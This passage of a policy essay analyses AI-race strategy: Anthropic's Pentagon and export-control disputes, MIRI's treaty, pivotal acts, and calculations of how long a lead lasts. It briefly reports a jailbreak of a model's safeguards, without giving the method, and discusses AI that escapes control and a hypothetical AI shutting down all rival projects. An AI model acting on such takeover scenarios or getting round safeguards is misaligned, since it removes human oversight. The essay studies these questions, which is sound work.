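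Amodei's refusal is awkward for anyone who defends the democratic lead by appealing to the authority of elected governments. The Pentagon answers to an elected president and wanted to use Claude only in lawful ways, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic can reply that it disobeyed no order, since a seller may decline a contract. The Pentagon also had other suppliers and announced agreements with eight of them on 1 May, so Anthropic had no monopoly that would have let it dictate military policy.

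Anthropic's better reply is that an agency can legally buy data on millions of Americans and have an AI search through it, because Congress wrote the relevant laws before AI could make much use of such data. "Any lawful purpose" would therefore include some of the surveillance that Amodei thinks no democracy should conduct. He wants Congress to forbid it. Without such a law, Anthropic's contract was one of the few barriers to it.

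This reply makes deference to the state conditional. Anthropic decided for itself what a democracy may do with AI, and it put its own judgment above that of officials whom voters had indirectly chosen. Critch feared that a laboratory planning to shut down its competitors would have this same confidence. Anthropic acted on it only to withhold a product, which is much less dangerous. But the company clearly doesn't believe that a decision is legitimate just because a democratic government made it, and the case for a lead can't rest on that belief either.

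The courts give the state-authority argument some support, since a judge ruled against a sitting president and the Pentagon. But they were also slow and cautious. Judge Lin suspended the designation within a month, but her main ruling took six months, half the shortest lead Anthropic hopes for. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military technology during an active conflict. Judges tend to defer to the government most in wartime, when a coalition would also be most tempted to use its lead.

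### The Commerce Department restricts foreigners' access

The June dispute began three days after Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They share an underlying system, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and was open only to selected partners working on cyberdefence. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that both were now subject to export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the controls covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

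The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards and make it identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic replied that several less capable models, including one of OpenAI's, could find the same weaknesses. It obeyed the order, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the order did not meet this standard.

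On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised officials earlier access to powerful new models, staff to help with tests, and substantial computing power. Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

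Anthropic's compliance with a legal order in June fits the claim that a company should not overrule the state. It had refused a contract in February, and it is reasonable to draw the line between refusing a contract and disobeying a legal order. If the Pentagon had invoked the Defense Production Act, Anthropic would have faced a harder choice between obeying an order and keeping to its own red lines.

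The June order, however, is a poor example of authority exercised through clear law. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, write that the administration used exactly the power Amodei had endorsed days earlier. That overlooks most of his conditions. *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block a model only after an independent assessment, only because of four specified dangers, and with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Cyberattacks are one of the four, but Lutnick acted under export law and did not give detailed reasons to Anthropic, which was suing another department. Outsiders could not easily tell whether he acted in good faith.

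The order also showed how little control America's partners would have. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, yet the controls excluded foreign governments, including allies. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the order the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips. The day after it was issued, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that anyone could download and run on their own machines, and promised that borders would not restrict access to it.

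Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, explained in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* that such models appeal to customers who cannot know whether the US government will cut off their access to future American models. Each cut-off encourages them to look for other suppliers. This weakens the plan, which relies on sharing AI to attract members to the coalition. A legally sovereign country that rents its AI from American companies may still lose access suddenly because of a letter from Washington.

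### MIRI turns to a treaty

By January 2024 MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In November 2025 its researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement for the international halt MIRI now favours.

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries could join. Members would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of outside researchers' estimate for GPT-4. They would track AI chips, keep large groups of them where inspectors could monitor their use, and ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect. The halt would last until people could develop superintelligence safely. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for this, and that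 better training methods could make the limits ineffective.

MIRI now relies on state authority as much as Anthropic does. It wants governments to pass laws, restrict chips and put pressure on countries that refuse. Yudkowsky would accept air strikes on rogue data centres. The appeal to elected governments therefore cannot separate the two positions.

| Question | Laboratory's pivotal act | Democratic lead | MIRI's treaty |
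|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises it? | The laboratory | Governments in the coalition | Governments that sign |
| What is China's place? | It has no say | It can join once it accepts the coalition's standards | It leads with the United States |
| Who builds more powerful AI? | The laboratory | Companies in the coalition | Nobody, until it is safe |
| Who must accept limits? | Everyone else | Mainly countries outside | Members and, under pressure, everyone else |

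Whether a coalition of democracies or a treaty with China does better on inclusion depends on where authority comes from. If it comes from a government's voters, the coalition does better. If it comes from the consent of those who must obey, the treaty does better, because China would help write the rules that bind it. The treaty would still fall well short of Ryan's standard. The United States and China together have only about a fifth of the world's people, and Ryan wants the countries most exposed to AI's dangers to be central to setting standards, and a body broader than any coalition to have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems.

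Whether anyone builds the technology matters more to people with no vote in either arrangement. Under a democratic lead, Kenyans and Indonesians have to trust that American companies can control their AI and that the American government will not abuse it. Under MIRI's treaty, they have to trust that inspectors would catch anyone who cheated, including the two countries in charge. They would have less to fear under the treaty because its rules would also bind the countries that wrote them. But they would have to wait, perhaps for decades, for the medicines and economic growth that Amodei expects powerful AI to bring.

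Inspection is the weak point of this alternative. The Fudan researchers doubt that it would work, because a company can train a model inside a private data centre and claim to have stopped. MIRI proposes tracking the chips, which are much easier to find than the research. Ryan notes that in 2001 the United States abandoned ten years of negotiations on biological weapons inspections, but he takes this as a reason to start designing AI inspections early.

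Amodei's stated position could move closer to MIRI's. For now he would regulate advanced AI like aircraft, but he writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the most powerful systems may soon look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and that governments might then need much stronger measures. Governments control nuclear materials partly by letting international inspectors into their own facilities, under agreements that the United States, Russia and China have all signed. If Amodei came to see AI the same way, it would be hard for him to leave China out.

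## How long it lasts: a temporary lead and a permanent end to the danger

MIRI's treaty would last until people could develop superintelligence safely. Anthropic wants democracies to have a "safe, near-term lead" over China, but it doesn't say what would have to happen before they could stop defending it. A pivotal act should end the acute risk period or give people enough time to end it. Whether a lead could do the same depends on how long it lasts and how its holder uses it.

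### Whether a pivotal act must buy a lot of time

A post on an alignment forum describes a hypothetical AI that shuts down every competing project, runs uploaded copies of its designers, and keeps them calm and sane while they work. The post's title describes this as a pivotal act that might not gain much time, because competitors are not the only possible reason to hurry.

A commenter objected that an act that doesn't buy ample time isn't pivotal. Another replied that, under Arbital's definition, an act only has to greatly improve the chance of a good outcome, and pointed to the fifty uploaded researchers, who might still fail to solve alignment. The first commenter accepted the correction. The wording of the definition supports it, but the example is weaker support than it seems. It shows only that a pivotal act need not guarantee success, since those researchers have almost unlimited time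 to check their work.

The author then offered a clearer case, in which the UN Security Council authorises an AI that permanently shuts down all unauthorised projects, one of which would almost certainly have killed everyone. For some other reason, people must still decide very quickly what goal to give the next powerful AI. One proposed goal has an unnoticed flaw that would lead humanity to die out peacefully over a few dozen generations. Launching the first AI greatly improved humanity's chances, even though people still had very little time to find the flaw.

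The author eventually changed the title for a different reason. A pivotal act has to be good, and shutting down competitors could do more harm than good because it also makes it easier for the winner to build an AI with a terrible goal. Another commenter added that people may be unable to tell in advance whether an act will be pivotal.

By this standard, a lead's value depends on how much its holder improves the odds, so a 12-month lead can matter and even a ten-year lead may not be long enough. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that he had never accepted the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the risk depends on how developers build it. If he is right, a developer could use even a short lead to make later systems much safer, but a lead that leaves the odds unchanged only postpones the danger.

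### What a lead can be used for

A lead ends nothing until somebody uses it. The table lists five possible uses and what would remain of each if rivals caught up.

| Use of the lead | Who names it | What remains if rivals catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Slower, safer development | Amodei | Better safety methods, if the work succeeds |
| Bargaining | Anthropic and Amodei | Any agreement that rivals still have reason to keep |
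| Defence | Anthropic and Amodei | Repaired software, and weapons that go out of date |
| Containment of autocracies | Amodei | Very little, since it depends on superiority |
| A lasting ban on rival projects | Neither | Nothing, unless somebody can still enforce it |

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes the lead as a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully. They would use only part of it, because he wants them to go fast enough to "comfortably beat the autocracies". He expects only a "slight moderation" in the speed of development, with laws and industry standards to manage the race among companies within democracies.

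In September, Amodei was more specific about what developers would do with extra time. According to The Indian Express, he wanted them to run their operations better, improve alignment and testing, and learn more about what happens inside their models. He also wanted society to have time to debate how it should use AI. Anthropic's policy paper also refers to "breathing room", but for governments to write rules.

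The paper is also the clearest source on bargaining. Anthropic hopes to win Beijing's cooperation on several subjects, but only AI governance bears directly on the acute risk, and an agreement on it would help only if it limited dangerous development. A favourable trade deal, for example, would leave both countries as free as before to build an AI that escapes.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines how a country with 100 million AI geniuses might use some of them for defence. Ten million could work on each of military strategy, drone production, weapons research and intelligence. Members of his coalition would produce drones and cyberdefences together and share what their AI-assisted spies learned. They would then be well placed to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments.

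None of these texts proposes a permanent ban on powerful AI outside the coalition. Amodei hoped in 2024 that adversaries would eventually give up competing, but the chip controls he relies on would delay them for only a few years.

A commenter on an alignment forum asked Anthropic to explain publicly how winning the race would lead to long-term security. The commenter assumed that this would require a strong military advantage. But Amodei expects physical obstacles to slow what powerful AI can do in the world, so it was unclear how the winner could gain that advantage before others caught up. The commenter also asked what would happen if the United States raced ahead and then learned that it could not safely continue. It would then need China's cooperation, which would probably be harder to get than before the race.

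Anthropic's policy paper partly answers the question about military power, since it predicts that armed forces will use new AI abilities within weeks. It doesn't answer the question about stopping. It says that talks with China go best when the United States is far ahead. But if the United States had just discovered that it must stop, it would be in a poor bargaining position, because China would know it had to stop anyway and could wait for its lead to run out.

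### How much restraint a pause requires

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and stops improving its models for *S* months of safety work. A rival that continues at full speed draws level after *L* months. If the work takes longer than that, the leader can finish it without losing its lead only if something slows the rival down:

rival's highest permissible pace = L ÷ S

A pace of 100% is the rival's normal speed, which is assumed for simplicity to be the same as the leader's. The table shows how fast the rival could go if the safety work took each of three lengths of time. Nobody knows how long the work would take.

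| Lead at the start | 6 months of work | 12 months of work | 36 months of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Two thirds | One third | One ninth |
| 12 months | Full speed | Full speed | One third |
| 24 months | Full speed | Full speed | Two thirds |

If the work takes three years, a leader with a 24-month lead can let its rival develop AI at two thirds of its normal pace. Better enforcement of chip controls might be enough to slow the rival that much. A leader with a four-month lead would have to hold its rival to one ninth of the normal pace, or four months of normal progress in three years. That is close to a complete halt, and would probably require an agreement with strict inspections or, if the rival refused, sabotage or some other use of force.

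A short lead therefore pushes a cautious leader towards measures that resemble a pivotal act. It could also give up the pause, and then the lead would have bought no time for safety work at all. A longer lead allows gentler treatment of the rival during the pause, but the leader usually has to slow the rival down to get that lead in the first place. If both sides are at full speed, the gap stays the same. To turn a six-month lead into a 24-month one over two years, the leader would have to hold its rival to a quarter of its normal pace:

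6 + (1 − ¼) × 24 = 24 months

To reach a 12-month lead, it would have to hold the rival to three-quarters speed, so Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months includes both a moderate slowdown and a very severe one.

With these figures, the two sides would also be level when the pause ends, which is the close race that Anthropic considers dangerous. A leader that began 24 months ahead and wanted to keep a 12-month lead would have to slow its rival to one third of its normal speed during three years of work. A leader that began 12 months ahead and wanted to keep its whole lead would have to stop its rival completely.

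The lead is harder to keep if the alignment work outlasts the chip controls. Suppose alignment takes five years and the controls work for three. The rival would return to full speed for the last two years and gain 24 months. A 24-month lead would then last until the work was done only if the rival made no progress in the first three years.

Short safety projects avoid most of these problems. If the work takes no longer than the lead, the leader can pause without having to slow anyone else down. AI could shorten the work by speeding up alignment research. If it did three years of work in four months, a four-month lead would be enough.

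The leader might also be able to do the work without stopping. Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training". If the leader continues at half speed for three years, the rival's permissible pace rises by half:

rival's highest permissible pace = ½ + L ÷ 36

A rival four months behind could then develop AI at 61% of its normal pace, instead of 11%, without catching up. A rival 12 months behind could go at 83%, and one 24 months behind at full speed. But the leader's own models would meanwhile advance by 18 months' worth of normal progress, and if they became dangerous before the safety work was finished, the leader would have to stop after all. Kumari reports that Amodei accepts that the size of the American lead limits how much democracies can slow down.

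All of this assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. If Chinese laboratories rely heavily on copying American models, as ChinaTalk argues, they would slow down when American companies did, and the leader would need less coercion. This is probably the most hopeful possibility for anyone who wants to use a modest lead for safety. But China's dependence on American AI would then be valuable, and a strategy that drives China to do its own research may reduce that dependence.

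### How large the lead is now

Bauschard asks supporters of the race what they mean by leading in AI: "Lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?" Bauschard also asks how a small advantage in the best models turns into military domination, when factories, energy, minerals and alliances matter too. Most published estimates of the lead measure only the quality of models.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. China's lag behind the United States may be different, though many people treat the two as the same because Chinese laboratories make many of the leading open models. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private, and if China's best model is among these, China could be less than four months behind. It could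 also be further behind if the best open model comes from an American company such as Google, OpenAI or Nvidia, which also release open models.

Direct comparisons with China give somewhat larger but vaguer figures. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony given to Congress in April, put Chinese models "several months or more" behind. In May, Anthropic estimated the gap at at least several months, and ChinaTalk later put it at 6–7 months. If the gap were six months, a three-year pause would require China to develop AI at one sixth of its normal pace.

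Companies also use models internally before releasing them, so comparing public models can miss part of the lead. A lead in unreleased models still helps with safety work and research, but outsiders have more trouble measuring it, and a rival is less certain how far behind it is.

How the gap has changed over time matters more than its exact size. Chinese laboratories have stayed fairly close behind American ones despite years of export controls, so they have recently advanced at close to the American pace. Much stricter enforcement might change this, but the controls have not yet slowed Chinese laboratories nearly as much as a long pause would require.

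Chan attributes China's progress to efficient research as well as to smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation. He thinks that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that American researchers recognise Chinese laboratories' published innovations as genuine. DeepSeek, for example, developed a method that uses less computation to select which parts of a long text a model attends to, and another Chinese laboratory adopted it. If Chan is right, closing every loophole would widen the gap by less than Anthropic hopes.

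He also doubts that China's government is racing to build AGI. In his account, its policymakers care more about using AI in factories, hospitals and robots. This could make a lead in the most advanced models easier to keep, because China would put less effort into catching up. It also weakens the case that China will build dangerous AI as fast as it can unless somebody prevents it.

### Ding's criticism of the deadline

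In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding accuses Anthropic of taking several doubtful assumptions on faith. The assumption that matters most for the length of a lead is that the next two years will decide the competition. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and says people have told him the whole time that AGI is two years away. He notes that in January 2025 Amodei predicted transformative AI for 2026–2027, but Anthropic's May 2026 paper was about 2028.

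The forecast may have moved less than this suggests, since Anthropic expects transformative AI "to have arrived" by 2028, which could mean it arrives in 2027. Ding's general complaint is still fair, because a policy that depends on a two-year window needs a better reason than the company's confidence in its own forecast.

Ding also doubts that a country could turn better AI into power so quickly. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and found that they took decades to spread. Electricity changed armies gradually, mainly through communications, transport and logistics.

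Ding finds early signs of the same problem in AI. When three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, they spent every Friday for a time cleaning up the AI's poor work. They also had to shift their own work to designing conditions in which AI agents could work well. Ding thinks such changes would take much longer across an economy or an army.

A reader who admired Ding's book replied that Ding had not taken seriously the possibility that AI doing AI research could bring massive improvement within a short time. The criticism is reasonable, and the faster progress Amodei reported in September strengthens it. But an AI can improve rapidly while ministries and factories adopt it slowly. Ding's evidence is therefore most useful for judging economic and military power. It is less useful for judging hacking or AI research, because a few people with enough computers can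 do a lot of either without waiting for the rest of the country.

If the important effects of AI are ten years away, a lead in 2028 may be gone before it matters. Ding argues that the drawbacks of export controls then look more serious, because China has time to build an independent chip industry that future controls cannot restrict. Amodei replies in a footnote that he would refuse to sell chips even if powerful AI were much further away. He believes China will build its own industry anyway, and that American chips would only help its AI developers in the meantime.

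Chan's evidence supports part of each argument. Chan traces China's chip programme back decades, which fits Amodei's reply, but thinks American controls made it a much higher priority. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese companies supplied almost 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025, partly because Nvidia could no longer sell its best products there. Chinese manufacturers also plan to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years, to 100,000 wafers a year, but they struggle to make these chips reliably without the best equipment. Chan concludes that the controls slow China in the near term but are unlikely to stop it in the long run.

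Ding also questions whether a larger lead makes AI safer. He cites a theoretical study by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding teams to a race can either increase or reduce the danger, depending on conditions. That study concerns the number of competitors, not the size of the lead, so it does not refute Anthropic. Ding's stronger objection is about cooperation. Governments may one day verify AI agreements with monitoring devices built into chips. If stricter controls led China to stop using American chips, the United States would gain bargaining power but make it harder to check that China was keeping an agreement.

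### Whether a lead could run away

To doubts about how long the lead would last, Anthropic responds that an advantage in compute will compound. It also regards Chinese advances in efficiency as a way to get more from compute, not a substitute for it. Differences in spending make Anthropic's argument plausible. According to Chan, Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four large American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. The American companies' average is about nine times Alibaba's yearly average.

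The extreme case is the "runaway advantage" that Amodei warned about. He raised it mainly as a reason to keep an authoritarian country from gaining it first, but the same process would give a democracy a lasting advantage too.

As in Bostrom's illustration, AI that improves itself does not necessarily increase the number of months between two competitors. Suppose each new generation takes the leader six months, and a rival starts the process six months later. At the same speed, the rival stays six months behind. If a shortage of compute makes it take 12 months per generation, the gap grows:

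| Generation | Leader finishes | Slower rival finishes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 months |
| 2 | Month 12 | Month 30 | 18 months |
| 3 | Month 18 | Month 42 | 24 months |

A runaway lead needs a lasting advantage in speed as well as a head start. Greater access to compute could give the leader that advantage for as long as export controls hold. But the rival could develop each new generation of AI faster by stealing models or copying the leader's methods, and the leader might run into technical limits that allow others to catch up.

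The lead also grows only if the leader continues this kind of self-improvement. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". A country that follows his advice gives up some of the growth that would have made its lead permanent. Ignoring the advice may give it a much longer lead, but by the method Amodei considers most likely to outrun human control. Democracies could let the lead grow first and pause afterwards, but they would have to recognise the last safe moment to stop.

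### A lasting advantage or a continuing contest

Several passages suggest that the companies want more than a temporary advantage. In his 2024 essay, Amodei hopes for a "durable advantage" and an "eternal 1991". Arena Magazine's *life liberty and superintelligence* took him to mean that AI might secure "the long-term hegemony of Western democracies". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei considers the view that AI will end autocracy as the industrial revolution ended feudalism, but he does not clearly adopt it. Anthropic's favourable scenario ends with a growing lead and an international order that democracies continue to dominate.

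In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that AI "resets the whole game board", which is close to alignment researchers' definition of a pivotal act as one that upsets the gameboard. But he was describing the technology and comparing it to nuclear weapons, which transformed world politics without giving any country permanent control.

Other passages suggest a less final outcome. Anthropic denies that the competition has a finish line, and Amodei expects chip controls to hold for only a few years. Together, the texts describe a temporary technical lead at an unusually important time, which democracies would try to turn into lasting political influence. The texts express the hope that the result will be permanent but contain no specific plan that would guarantee it.

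Lasting influence for the democracies would not by itself end the acute risk period, because their own companies could still build an AI that escapes. A reliable worldwide halt could end the danger even if China were as powerful as the United States. A critic of American dominance has argued that if rivals could always catch up, the United States might have to keep using military threats to enforce AI safety, and that this would create a new danger of war.

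Amodei's coalition offers one way to turn a lead into a lasting end to the danger. He hopes that "the entire world would eventually join", and he wants members to coordinate their rules for testing advanced AI. If every country joined, and the rules reliably stopped any company from building an AI it could not control, nobody would be left to cause the catastrophe. This would take much more than the rules he proposes now. Members would also keep full authority over their own affairs, so the protection would last only as long as every country capable of building such an AI chose to stay.
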